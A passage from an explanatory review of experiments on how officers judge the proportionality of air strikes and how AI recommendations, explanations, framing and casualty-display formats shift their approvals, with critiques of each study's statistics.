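
- Treating them as civilians, as the Protocol requires in case of doubt, gives 10 expected civilian deaths.
- Giving each a 57.6% chance of being a fighter, the average estimate in study 1c, gives 4 + (6 × 0.424), or about 6.5.
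- Assuming they are all fighters gives 4.

A commander who would accept at most eight civilian deaths for this target would refuse the strike on a count of ten and approve it on a count of 6.5 or four, applying the same standard each time. If the commander also counts killing the six as a military gain, the assumption about their status affects both the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage.

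More intelligence could resolve the doubt. In 2002 Israel killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh along with 14 Palestinian bystanders. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the government commission that investigated the attack stressed the need for "positive" intelligence, especially on whether civilians are near the target. A commander who follows that advice would try to find out who the six are before judging whether the strike is proportionate.

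The bystander studies recruited members of the public, so they cannot show how often officers make the same assumption. Danielson and colleagues found some evidence that participants with military ties were more willing to fire on the unidentified person. They also cite research on police shootings that found less racial bias in trained police officers than in civilians.

### Judging a strike afterwards

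Investigators face a different problem, because they know how the strike turned out and have to set that aside. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, tested whether laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience can do this. According to *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, they based one of their three scenarios on an air strike on a stolen truck in Kunduz, Afghanistan. They gave all participants the same facts, but told some that no civilians had died and others that civilians had.

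Knowing the outcome biased people's judgments of whether the decision was proportionate. People with operational experience may be less prone to this bias than legal experts, which would be a concern for any system that relies on lawyers to review strikes.

Political views may also affect these judgments. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings of suspected terrorists. The respondents' judgments responded to the legally relevant facts but also correlated with their ideology. Legal training may reduce some other biases. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken and Sarel (2025) found that it made judges less susceptible to framing, although the study concerned constitutional law, where proportionality is a different test.

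### Does disagreement mean the rule fails?

De Wijze and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on how well the proportionality rule protects civilians, even when both sides try to follow it. Two Israeli law professors replied in the 2019 report.

Amichai Cohen objects to the idea that the proportionality rule should produce a number. In his account, its drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and civilians get most of their protection from the precautions that surround the decision. For him, these include warning civilians where possible and leaving the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects. The attacking force must also investigate whenever civilians are hurt. Cohen adds that international courts have rarely convicted anyone of violating the rule, and only when the defendant had also failed to take precautions.

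This makes the disagreement less damaging, but a commander who has taken every precaution may still expect 40 deaths and must decide whether that is too many. The lack of convictions also fits the researchers' conclusion that courts could rarely justify convicting an officer when experts disagree this much.

Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes some of the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule and to conflicting moral intuitions, and some to different assumptions about the military advantage. The experiment is weak on this last point because participants read that destroying the headquarters would have considerable strategic value, but not how many lives it would save or how much it would shorten the war. Two officers could agree on how to weigh deaths against advantage and still give very different maximums because one expected the attack to end the war and the other expected the enemy to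 recover in a week.

Kremnitzer suggests expressing the military advantage in lives saved where possible, and asking what civilian toll one's own side would accept if the enemy attacked a similar target. Some disagreement would probably remain, and an experiment that stated the advantage this way would show how much. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says that the researchers had hoped experts could specify how many deaths a given amount of military value permits, but that nobody can.

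Another reason for caution is that commanders usually approve or refuse a particular plan and rarely have to name a maximum. An officer whose maximum is 60 and one whose maximum is 200 will both accept ten deaths and refuse 1,000. Statman and colleagues acknowledge that experts agree on extreme cases, and suggest that the treaty's drafters may have had only those in mind. They believe that most strikes fall in between, but give no figures. If most strikes are extreme cases, officers agree far more often than the experiment implies.

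Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan want to keep the rule. They argue that soldiers under threat tend to become more permissive about force, and that having to think about civilian deaths helps correct this. They also think the duty to minimise harm gives civilians considerable protection, though nobody has tested with similar methods whether armies follow it reliably. A later philosophical article, *In Bello Proportionality*, proposes understanding the rule through virtue ethics, which focuses more on the character of the person deciding than on finding a correct number.

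### Measuring AI's effect without an answer key

Suppose officers shown an AI recommendation give a median maximum of 80 deaths for the headquarters, instead of 50. The recommendation has changed their judgment, but it is hard to say whether the new judgment is worse, because both numbers are well within the range that officers choose without AI.

Greater agreement wouldn't show that the officers' judgments were reliable either. If nearly all of them now answered between 75 and 85, they would pass the agreement test that every group failed, but they might all have copied the same number from the screen. Statman and colleagues point out that agreement is necessary for reliable judgment but not sufficient, since experts can agree on a mistake.

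Researchers can still check whether AI advice makes officers less sensitive to factors that should matter. Without AI, officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. If that difference disappeared when a system recommended both strikes, officers would no longer be doing part of what the rule requires. Researchers can also vary something that should not matter, such as whether outcomes are worded as gains or losses, and see whether the answers change.

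The factual estimates behind a proportionality judgment are easier to check than the judgment itself, because researchers can compare casualty forecasts with actual tolls without agreeing on what counts as excessive. Investigators can sometimes also establish who unidentified people were, and so learn how often the assumption that they were fighters was wrong.

A strike's outcome is a poor guide to the commander's judgment. Broude and Levy's results suggest that knowing the toll would bias how people judge the commander who ordered the strike. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* notes that lawyers have to examine each attack, so casualty totals for a whole war are no better a guide.

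The wide spread of human answers also makes AI's influence harder to detect. When the middle half of officers' maximums runs from 30 to 200, a small study could easily miss the effect of a recommendation that shifts everyone's maximum by ten deaths. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing one strike with a fixed casualty estimate, randomly assigning participants to different versions of the advice, and comparing how many in each group approve the strike.

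## Experiments with Israeli personnel: the same strike advised by AI or by an analyst

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross, 2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*) describes the study mentioned earlier, in which people were less willing to approve a strike based on information from an AI system than from a human intelligence officer. In its two experiments, a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve simulated strikes.

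In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description that predates the results, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler considered two outcomes possible. Officers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because they worry about the AI's limitations and about who is accountable for its mistakes.

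### A copy of a real targeting system

The researchers built a replica of the interface and functions of a decision-support system in military use, and tested participants' decisions with it. Everyone who got the AI's advice was therefore reacting to the same software, whereas a survey that only mentions "an AI system" leaves each participant to imagine a different one. But the results may depend on how that software looks and works. For instance, a prominent confidence score might increase or reduce the difference between the effects of AI and human advice.

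Expected collateral damage was low in some strikes and high in others. In the second experiment, the researchers added "explainable AI" features, which show the user what a recommendation is based on. A reader's comment on Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reprints the study's abstract, describes these features as three points of source data. For the rocket officer in the apartment building, these might be a phone signal from the third floor, drone footage of him arriving, and a neighbour's report.

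### How large was the gap?

Participants preferred human intelligence most strongly when collateral damage was high, and the preference weakened when they saw more detail. Shandler and colleagues conclude in their abstract that explainable features reduced the aversion to AI, while Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in his own essay that more detailed information eliminated the gap.

The direction of the effect is clear, but neither account gives approval rates, certainty scores or effect sizes. A gap of three percentage points would matter much less to a targeting unit than a gap of 30.

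The number of participants gives a rough idea of how small a gap the study could have detected. Suppose researchers split 2,015 people evenly between two experiments, and then between AI and human advice. Each group has about 504 people, and each person judges one strike. If about half of each group approves, the 95% margin of error for the gap between two groups is:

1.96 × √(0.25/504 + 0.25/504) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points

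In a study like this, a gap of less than six points could easily be due to chance. The estimate would be more precise if each person judged several strikes, but an estimate for high-damage strikes alone would be less precise if only half the participants saw them.

With this much uncertainty, the added detail has not necessarily "eliminated" the gap just because the gap is no longer statistically significant. Suppose the gap was nine points in the first experiment and three in the second. Only the first would be statistically significant, but the true gap in the second could be anywhere from about −3 to 9 points. The six-point change between the experiments would also be smaller than its own margin of error, about 8.7 points.

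To show that detail made the difference, researchers would have to test directly whether the gap changed. Ideally, they would also decide at random who sees the detail, because people recruited separately for the second experiment might have trusted AI more to begin with.

### What "no automation bias" means here

Shereshevsky reports that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, although he calls their work a single study with clear limitations. The result counts against the idea that soldiers give advice more weight because it comes from a machine, but it doesn't show that they trust the machine the right amount.

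The officers who checked the list of 100 names were averse to the system but still trusted it too much. Researchers can help reveal this combination by including a group that gets no advice. If 40% of officers would approve a strike on a schoolteacher with no recommendation, 60% on an AI's and 70% on an analyst's, the AI has raised approval less than the analyst has, but still by 20 points. Researchers can also include advice they know is wrong, as some other experiments have done.

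### Who approved more strikes

According to the comment under Schneier's post, the article also found that approval was higher among participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary, among men and among political conservatives. It also found that technological literacy was related to participants' certainty about their decisions.

Researchers can randomly assign the source of the advice, but not a person's sex or politics, so these traits may not cause the higher approval. For example, men might be more likely to have served in combat units, and combat service might be what raises approval.

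The traits also relate to approval in general, which is separate from trust in AI. A vengeful officer who approves 80% of strikes whether AI or an analyst recommends them has no preference between the two. To find out whether vengeful officers trust AI more, researchers would have to compare the gap between approval of AI-advised and analyst-advised strikes in more and less vengeful participants.

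Vengefulness is the most legally troubling of these traits because revenge is not a military advantage. If two officers see the same target and casualty estimate, and one approves the strike out of anger, that officer's decision rests on a factor the proportionality rule excludes. This could happen with human or AI advice. Vengefulness may affect decisions more than the source of the advice does, but the two can't be compared without effect sizes for both.

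Certainty also matters because an officer who feels unsure has good reason to ask for another drone flight, which would help fulfil the duty to verify the target. If people who are comfortable with technology feel surer of their decisions without making better ones, they may skip that extra flight.

### Why the gap might widen with civilian harm

Participants may have thought the AI was more likely to be wrong. If the chance of success counts in judging proportionality, as the ICTY's prosecutors argued, an officer should accept fewer civilian deaths when the identification is less reliable.

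Suppose an officer would accept up to 20 civilian deaths if she were certain of killing the man who directs the rocket fire. She believes that analysts identify such people correctly 85% of the time and that the AI does so 70% of the time. Her limits are then:

- On the analyst's advice: 0.85 × 20 = 17 deaths
- On the AI's advice: 0.70 × 20 = 14 deaths

(Counting the man himself as a possible civilian would lower both limits slightly.) She would approve a strike with three expected deaths on either source's advice, but would approve one with 15 only on the analyst's. She distrusts the AI equally in both cases, but that distrust changes only the second decision.

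The same thing can happen across a whole group. Most officers' limits are probably well above three deaths, so the source of the advice rarely changes the decision on a low-damage strike. It changes the decision more often when the expected toll is close to many officers' limits. The gap can therefore widen even if nobody trusts the AI less when more lives are at stake.

Whether the officer is making a mistake depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI really is right 70% of the time and the analysts 85%, her reliance on each is well calibrated. If the AI is instead right 90% of the time, she is turning down the better source. An approval gap alone cannot show whether the participants were right to prefer human advice.

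Fear of blame could produce the same pattern. An officer who expects an inquiry after a strike with many civilian deaths may find it easier to defend trusting an experienced analyst than trusting a program. This fear would also grow with the number of expected deaths, but better software would not necessarily reduce it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking participants how likely the identification is to be correct. If participants thought the AI and the analyst were equally likely to be right but still approved fewer of the strikes the AI recommended, doubts about accuracy could not explain the difference.

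### Approving less and judging better

Lower approval improves compliance with the proportionality rule only if officers refuse the excessive strikes. In a hypothetical example, two units review the same ten proposals, and everyone agrees on which are excessive. Both units approve the same eight on an analyst's advice, but they react differently when the advice comes from an AI.

| Proposed targets | Expected civilian deaths per strike | Excessive? | Approved on analyst's advice (both units) | Approved on AI's advice (unit A) | Approved on AI's advice (unit B) |
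|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four artillery batteries | 2 | No | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two missile launchers about to fire on a city | 25 | No | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two lone sentries | 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two truck repair workshops | 25 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **All strikes approved** | | | **8** | **6** | **6** |
| **Excessive strikes approved** | | | **2** | **0** | **2** |

The two units are equally averse to the AI. In both, approval falls from 80% to 60%, and all the extra refusals are for high-damage strikes. Researchers who recorded only approval rates at each level of damage could not distinguish the two units.

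Unit A has stopped both excessive strikes. Unit B approves as many excessive strikes as before, and they now make up a third of its strikes instead of a quarter. Its extra refusals are lawful, because the proportionality rule never requires anyone to attack, but they have allowed two missile launchers to fire on a city.

Still, aversion was strongest at high collateral damage, which is mildly encouraging because a strike on a given target is more likely to be excessive when more civilians would die. If a unit refused two of the eight approved strikes at random, it would stop an average of 0.5 excessive strikes. If it instead chose the two at random from the four strikes with 25 expected deaths, it would stop an average of one. But it would also spare an average of one missile launcher, so this is a crude way to protect civilians.

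A follow-up experiment could distinguish the two units by varying the target's value as well as the expected deaths, much as De Wijze and colleagues did with the headquarters and the air base.

### Do explanations improve judgment?

When explanations close the gap, officers treat the AI's advice as they would an analyst's and make the same mistakes. In the example, both units would go back to approving eight strikes. Unit A would do worse, because it would again bomb the two workshops. Unit B would still bomb the workshops, but it would also destroy the missile launchers. Whether explanations help therefore depends on which mistakes officers make without them.

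The gap can also close either because officers approve more strikes on AI advice or because they approve fewer on human advice. Suppose that, without the source data, they approve 70% of strikes on human advice and 60% on AI advice. If both figures are 70% once officers see the data, it has made them more willing to accept the AI's advice. If both are 60%, it has made them more demanding of the analysts. Approval rates for all four groups would show which happened.

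Shandler and colleagues conclude that explainable features also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. That would be valuable if it meant officers got better at spotting weak recommendations. But someone can think hard about a bad recommendation and still accept it, particularly if the explanation leaves out the recommendation's main weakness.

A better test would give some officers strong evidence and others weak evidence that looks just as convincing at a glance. Suppose there is an even chance that the rocket officer is in the building, and that each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if he is there as if he is not. If the phone signal, the drone footage and the neighbour's report are independent, the odds that he is there are:

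3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%

Now suppose the three items are a phone signal, a call and a text message, all from the same phone. If he has lent the phone to his brother, all three are misleading for the same reason. Together they may be worth little more than one piece of evidence, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability.

Both versions of the screen show three points of source data, but the points are independent of each other in only one. If explanations improve judgment, officers should approve the strike more often when they see that version. If approval rises equally for both, the explanations have only made the advice more persuasive.

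Even a careful officer can assess only what is on the screen. Clive Robinson, another commenter on Schneier's post, who says he used to work with intelligence analysts, points out that a user who sees some of the inputs cannot tell whether the system has left out others. For example, the database might contain a sighting of the rocket officer's car leaving an hour ago without showing it to the user. In Robinson's experience, when people handled every stage, they could double-check information and rate its reliability, and an analyst would notice enough of what someone had left out to be cautious.

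If adding three lines of source data makes officers accept an AI's advice as readily as an analyst's, a company can increase acceptance of its product without making it more accurate. An army that buys such a system should therefore ask how often users reject its bad recommendations with and without the source data, and not just whether overall acceptance rises.

### From simulated strikes to real ones

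The participants knew that nobody would die. It is hard to predict how this affected them, because a real commander might be more cautious knowing that the deaths will be real, or more willing to strike because the enemy is firing at friendly troops. Researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre tried to get closer to real behaviour by putting people in realistic simulations and recording whether they chose to shoot. However, that simplified choice is quite different from judging the civilian harm of a planned air strike.

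Participants also knew that researchers were studying them, and one commenter on Schneier's post wonders whether this changed how they reacted. They may well have tried to look careful, but if both groups became equally cautious, approval would fall by a similar amount in each and the gap would stay about the same. Being observed would explain the gap only if participants felt a greater need to look careful when the advice came from AI. That is plausible, given the amount of public criticism of AI in targeting. It might also explain why the gap was largest for the deadliest strikes, where careless approval would look worst.

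The lack of time pressure is a more serious problem. A participant with one simulated strike has no queue of other targets and no superior demanding an answer. Shandler and colleagues cite reports that some operators in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants. According to Fortune (2024), however, the Israeli military says it does not carry out strikes when the expected collateral damage is excessive. An officer who is sceptical of AI in an experiment could still approve its suggestions almost automatically near the end of a long shift.

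Officers who trust an AI less than they trust analysts can still approve more excessive strikes on its advice if it proposes more strikes. Suppose an AI proposes 50 strikes in the time that analysts need to propose ten, with the same mix of targets as in the table. Unit B would approve 30 of the AI's proposals, ten of them excessive, and eight of the analysts' proposals, two of them excessive. Shereshevsky considers the speed and scale of AI targeting a more serious risk than automation bias.

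Officers can distrust AI advice only if they know that it comes from AI. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the military had obtained its intelligence, so the leaders could not tell whether it came from human analysts. The source may also be unclear when an analyst checks an AI's suggestion and passes it on under their own name. The commander may then trust it as much as any other work by that analyst, even if the check took only a few seconds.

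## Experiments that change the wording and presentation of a strike option

The wording of a recommendation can change how it comes across, even when the strike and the source, whether an AI or an analyst, stay the same. Psychologists have studied the effects of wording on civilian decisions for decades. The few experiments on military decisions mostly changed how the war or the mission was described and kept the format of the casualty figure the same.

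### Gains and losses

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. The results fit prospect theory, their account of decisions under risk, in which people tend to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and accept it when they look like losses.

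A commander could face a similar choice over the rocket officer's apartment building. Suppose a bomb is certain to kill six of the 20 residents. A smaller missile will probably harm none of them, but it has a 30% chance of setting off rockets in the basement and killing all 20. Both weapons have an expected toll of six deaths, since 0.30 × 20 = 6. Prospect theory predicts that more commanders will choose the bomb if the screen shows survivors ("14 residents will survive" against "a 70% chance that all 20 survive"), and that more will choose the missile if it shows deaths.

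The theory is less helpful on whether to strike at all, because refusing is also a gamble. The officer might fire more rockets tomorrow.

Attribute framing, which means describing one feature of a single option in positive or negative terms, is a closer match for a recommendation that contains a single plan to accept or reject. In 1988 the psychologist Irwin Levin and his colleagues found that people thought better of a medical treatment with a "50% success rate" than of one with a "50% failure rate". By the same logic, a commander might think better of a strike if told that 14 of 20 residents will survive than if told that it will kill six.

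### Officers told that they are losing

In *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, Roblyer (2009) applied prospect theory to targeting in two experiments with about 355 US military officers and defence civilians. The participants were studying or teaching at Air Force colleges. The officers were majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, and participants in the first experiment had served for about 15 years on average.

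In Roblyer's model, a person keeps a running tally while reading about a possible strike. News of a valuable target moves the tally towards attacking, and news of nearby civilians moves it away. The person stops looking for information and decides when the tally reaches a threshold in either direction. Roblyer expected people who thought they were losing the war to need less persuading to attack, and to give more weight to the target than to the civilians.

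Participants read about an urgent airstrike in a fictional country. Roblyer randomly varied whether the target was a meeting of two enemy deputy commanders or of two low-level operatives, whether the strike would probably kill five civilians or 30, and whether American forces were winning or losing.

The materials also ruled out other ways of attacking and included a legal opinion that the strike was lawful and the expected deaths proportionate. The experiments therefore measured people's willingness to carry out a strike that lawyers had already cleared, not their own view of whether the harm was excessive.

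| What differed | Support in experiment 1 | Support in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy commanders or low-level operatives | 70% or 56% | 84% or 48% |
| 5 or 30 expected civilian deaths | 72% or 54% | 74% or 57% |
| Losing or winning, across all strikes | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Losing or winning, when the strike would kill the commanders and 30 civilians | 75% or 54% | No significant difference |

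Losing a war is a fact about the situation, so this is not framing in the strict sense. Losing might also affect the military advantage, since killing two enemy commanders could matter more to an army close to defeat.

The 21-point gap in the last row is the main evidence that losing makes officers more willing to accept civilian deaths, but this evidence is weaker than Roblyer suggests. His test of the gap has two degrees of freedom, when a comparison of two groups should have one. Statistical software can produce two when it tests whether both groups' averages are zero rather than whether they differ. That would explain why, in the second experiment, he reports a significant difference between average support scores of 5.25 and 5.04, on a scale from −10 to 10, among only 41 people.

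About 56 people in the first experiment considered the strike on the commanders that would kill 30 civilians. If half of them were on the losing side, the 95% margin of error for the gap is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/28 + 0.54 × 0.46/28) ≈ 0.24, or 24 percentage points

The gap could therefore be due to chance, although this rough calculation leaves out Roblyer's adjustment for each person's initial leaning.

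Roblyer found the opposite pattern when the strike would kill 30 civilians and only two low-level operatives. In the second experiment, 25% of people on the losing side supported the strike, compared with 38% on the winning side. He calls this a "fool's bet" and suggests that an army in trouble is least able to withstand the backlash. That is plausible, but his model can now be used to explain why a losing side would be either more or less willing to strike. His test for this gap has the same problem, and the groups were even smaller.

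More strikingly, at least a quarter of each group supported killing 30 civilians to stop two low-level operatives. The legal opinion may have reassured those who read it, but Roblyer made the opinion available to everyone, so the experiment could not measure its effect. That effect is worth testing because a targeting system could easily display "legal review complete" beside a recommendation.

Winning or losing had a clearer effect before participants learned about the target. After each screen in the first experiment, they reported which way they were leaning, from −100 (definitely do not attack) to 100 (definitely attack). Just after reading about the war, participants on the losing side averaged 64 and those on the winning side averaged 27. Most of that gap closed once they learned what the target was. When the casualty estimate appeared, the overall average fell from 64 to 31 among participants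 shown an estimate of five deaths, and to −4 among those shown an estimate of 30.

Roblyer thinks the 12 screens that followed the news about the war may have distracted participants from it. Only 78% of participants later remembered whether their side was winning or losing, while 96% remembered the casualty figure. A commander in a real war would not forget so easily which side was winning, so the experiment may understate the effect of that news.

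In the second experiment, participants could choose what to read. More than 90% opened information about the target before information about the civilians, possibly because the target button was higher on the screen. If the button's position did matter, a software designer could get more commanders to look at the civilian information first by moving the button. When the strike would kill the commanders and 30 civilians, participants on the losing side decided after reading an average of 7.9 items, compared with 9.9 on the winning side. This gap is probably large enough to remain statistically significant in a corrected test.

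Roblyer also looked for the effect in records of the second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Over about six years, each additional attack in Jerusalem, Haifa or the Tel Aviv area was associated with about 20% more Palestinian civilian deaths from Israeli military operations on each of the next three days. He interprets this as Israeli leaders caring less about civilian harm when they felt they were losing. But he had no data on the number of Israeli operations, and an army that launches more raids after an attack will probably kill more civilians even if its commanders judge each raid as they did before. Roblyer controlled for the number of militants killed, but that is only a rough substitute for the number of raids.

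### Plain language and a 50% chance

*Shaping Choices* (2025), a paper from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, comes closer to a strict test of framing because the researchers changed the wording and kept the odds the same. They gave each of 274 American undergraduates one of two missions, both of which could harm civilians. In one, a task force has found a wanted man in a residential building. In the other, it has to deal with explosives in a village.

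Some students read only a description full of military jargon, while others also read a version simplified by AI. The researchers then described the mission as having either a 50% chance of success or a 50% chance of failure.

| Version | Average desirability of military action | Difference in standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-simplified text or jargon | 6.48 or 5.74 | 0.43 |
| "Success" or "failure" wording | 6.43 or 5.88 | 0.31 |

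Both differences are statistically significant but fairly small. Neither the simplified text nor the "success" wording significantly changed how many students chose to take military action. With about 137 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than 12 percentage points. A yes-or-no answer also hides small changes of opinion, because someone who moves from strongly opposed to mildly opposed still refuses. A slight change in desirability would therefore mainly change the answers of people who were already close to approving.

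The effect of the AI text is hard to interpret because students who saw it had also read the jargon version. They may have liked the mission more because the simplified version was clearer, or because they had read about it twice. A third group that read the jargon version twice would have helped separate these explanations.

The paper also contradicts itself on workload. In the results, students who saw the AI text reported a higher workload (6.49 compared with 5.74), but in the discussion the researchers write that the AI text lowered it. Someone may have copied the wrong figures, because the workload averages are almost identical to the desirability averages for the same groups and the standard deviations match exactly. The researchers also conclude that AI simplification can improve comprehension, but the only difference in comprehension they report is between the two missions.

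The experiment changed the wording about mission success, not civilian deaths. Students could have read "failure" to mean that Phantom escapes or that the strike kills his neighbours. A student who imagined dead neighbours had a good reason, beyond the change of tone, to find the mission less desirable. Describing the toll as either "six of 20 residents will die" or "14 of 20 will survive" would leave much less room for different interpretations.

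### Changing the plan after the choice

Software can also change what a commander sees after the decision. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly gave them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Many did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026) addresses it in military contexts.

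An officer planning a strike might choose the smaller of two bombs and later see a final plan that lists the larger one. If she doesn't notice the change, she may defend the larger bomb as her own choice.

Some people who seem not to notice a switch may notice it and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports behavioural and pupil-size evidence that many participants do notice. Officers who miss a change need a clearer display, such as one showing the old and new weapons side by side. A clearer display would do little for officers who notice the change but assume that someone senior approved it. A software prompt to state whether they still approve the strike with the larger bomb might work better for them.

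### One estimate shown four ways

None of these experiments changed the format of the casualty figure, so predictions about its effect have to rest on related evidence. In the earlier example of a 60-resident apartment block, between 12 and 29 people might still be inside after an evacuation, and a strike with more than 20 expected casualties needed higher approval. If the software settles on 12, it could present the estimate in several ways:

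| What the screen shows | What the commander cannot tell |
|---|---|
| "Expected casualties: 12" | The number could be as high as 29 |
| "Expected casualties: 12 to 29" | Which end of the range is more likely |
| "80% of residents unharmed" | The strike is expected to kill or injure everyone still inside |
| "Below approval threshold" | Whether the estimate is one casualty or 20 |

The claim that 80% of residents would be unharmed is accurate because 48 of the 60 registered residents are elsewhere. A designer could raise the figure by counting more people who were never in danger. If the count covered a neighbourhood of 1,200 people, the same strike would leave 99% of residents unharmed.

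Levin's work and *Shaping Choices* suggest that commanders would view the strike more favorably if they saw the share of people expected to be unharmed. They might not approve it more often, however, since the students' decisions did not change. The choice of group used to calculate that share could matter more than the positive wording, because it can hide that everyone in the building is expected to be harmed. Showing the number of casualties and the number of people inside would prevent this.

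The closest evidence on presenting an estimate as a number or a range concerns probabilities. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test whether precise probabilities bias decisions. Participants given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, contrary to the usual worry that precise figures make people too bold.

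A commander who sees "a 40% chance that more than 20 people are still inside" might therefore be more likely to ask for another drone flight than one who reads that the building is "probably mostly empty". There is less support for concluding that a range would work better than a single figure, because a casualty count of 12 is also a precise number, even though it doesn't show how likely it is to be right.

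Numbers may have a different effect on the analysts who produce them. Friedman and colleagues also found that people who estimated probabilities became more overconfident when they had to use numbers, especially if they were poor at estimating. An analyst who has to enter the exact share of residents who have left may become too sure of a guess, and the commander may treat it as a measurement. Training might help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments under uncertainty.

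*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgment is true from the analyst's confidence in that probability. Two analysts might both put the chance that a building is nearly empty at 75%, one from watching people leave all afternoon and the other from phone signals during a power cut. A commander should want to know which analyst supplied the figure, because further checking is much more likely to change the estimate based on phone signals.

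An approval limit could act as an anchor for the commander's judgment. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

That is only an inference. The anchoring test by De Wijze and colleagues was inconclusive, and it used a forecast for one strike, not an approval limit. A commander may reasonably take a high limit as a sign that headquarters considers the operation important. Officers who approve more strikes under a higher limit may therefore be following what they think their superiors want.

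The words "below approval threshold" replace the number that the commander needs to judge proportionality, and a busy officer may take them to mean that the strike is approved.

Researchers could test all of these displays by giving officers the same strike and randomly changing only how the screen presents the estimate. They would need many more participants than Roblyer had for his key comparison. For an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in approval between two displays, when about half of officers would approve, each group needs about:

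(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25/0.10² ≈ 392 people

The researchers should also record whether officers ask for more intelligence, since a good display might lead officers to check the building before deciding. Afterwards, the researchers could show each officer the other displays and ask whether the decision should have been different. If an officer approved the strike at "80% unharmed" but would refuse it after learning that everyone inside is expected to be a casualty, the officer lacked the information needed to judge it.

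## Experiments that measure whether people follow right and wrong advice

The experiments so far could show that advice changed people's decisions, but not whether people were right to follow it. When a question has a known answer, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or whether a man is holding a rifle, researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Experiments of this kind test whether people can identify a target, not how they weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

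When a person and an adviser disagree on a two-way question, one of them must be right. If they make their mistakes independently, the person should side with whichever of them is right more often. Take someone who is right 75% of the time, with an adviser who is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is:

(0.90 × 0.25) ÷ (0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75) = 0.75

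If the adviser is right only half the time, the chance falls to 0.25, and the same person should ignore the advice. In all three of the main experiments below, the advice was right about half the time, but the participants didn't know that.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by checking the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In the hardest rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

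After each first answer, participants usually got a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described some advisers as having "extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right, so advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. The description was therefore strictly framing, although participants had good reason to think it indicated how reliable the adviser was.

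People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as well tested raised that share by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. People with no background in AI changed their answers in about 20% of rounds with AI advice, people with a moderate background in 25%, and people with the most extensive background in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

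However, these rates include switches to the right answer as well as to the wrong one. The participants also did little better than guessing in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, and would be sensible to follow one that really had been extensively tested.

### West Point cadets

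In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations and received a small amount of course credit for completing the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people aged 25 or younger in the 2022 survey who had attended university.

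| Advice | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
|---|---|---|
| From a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| From an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| From an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

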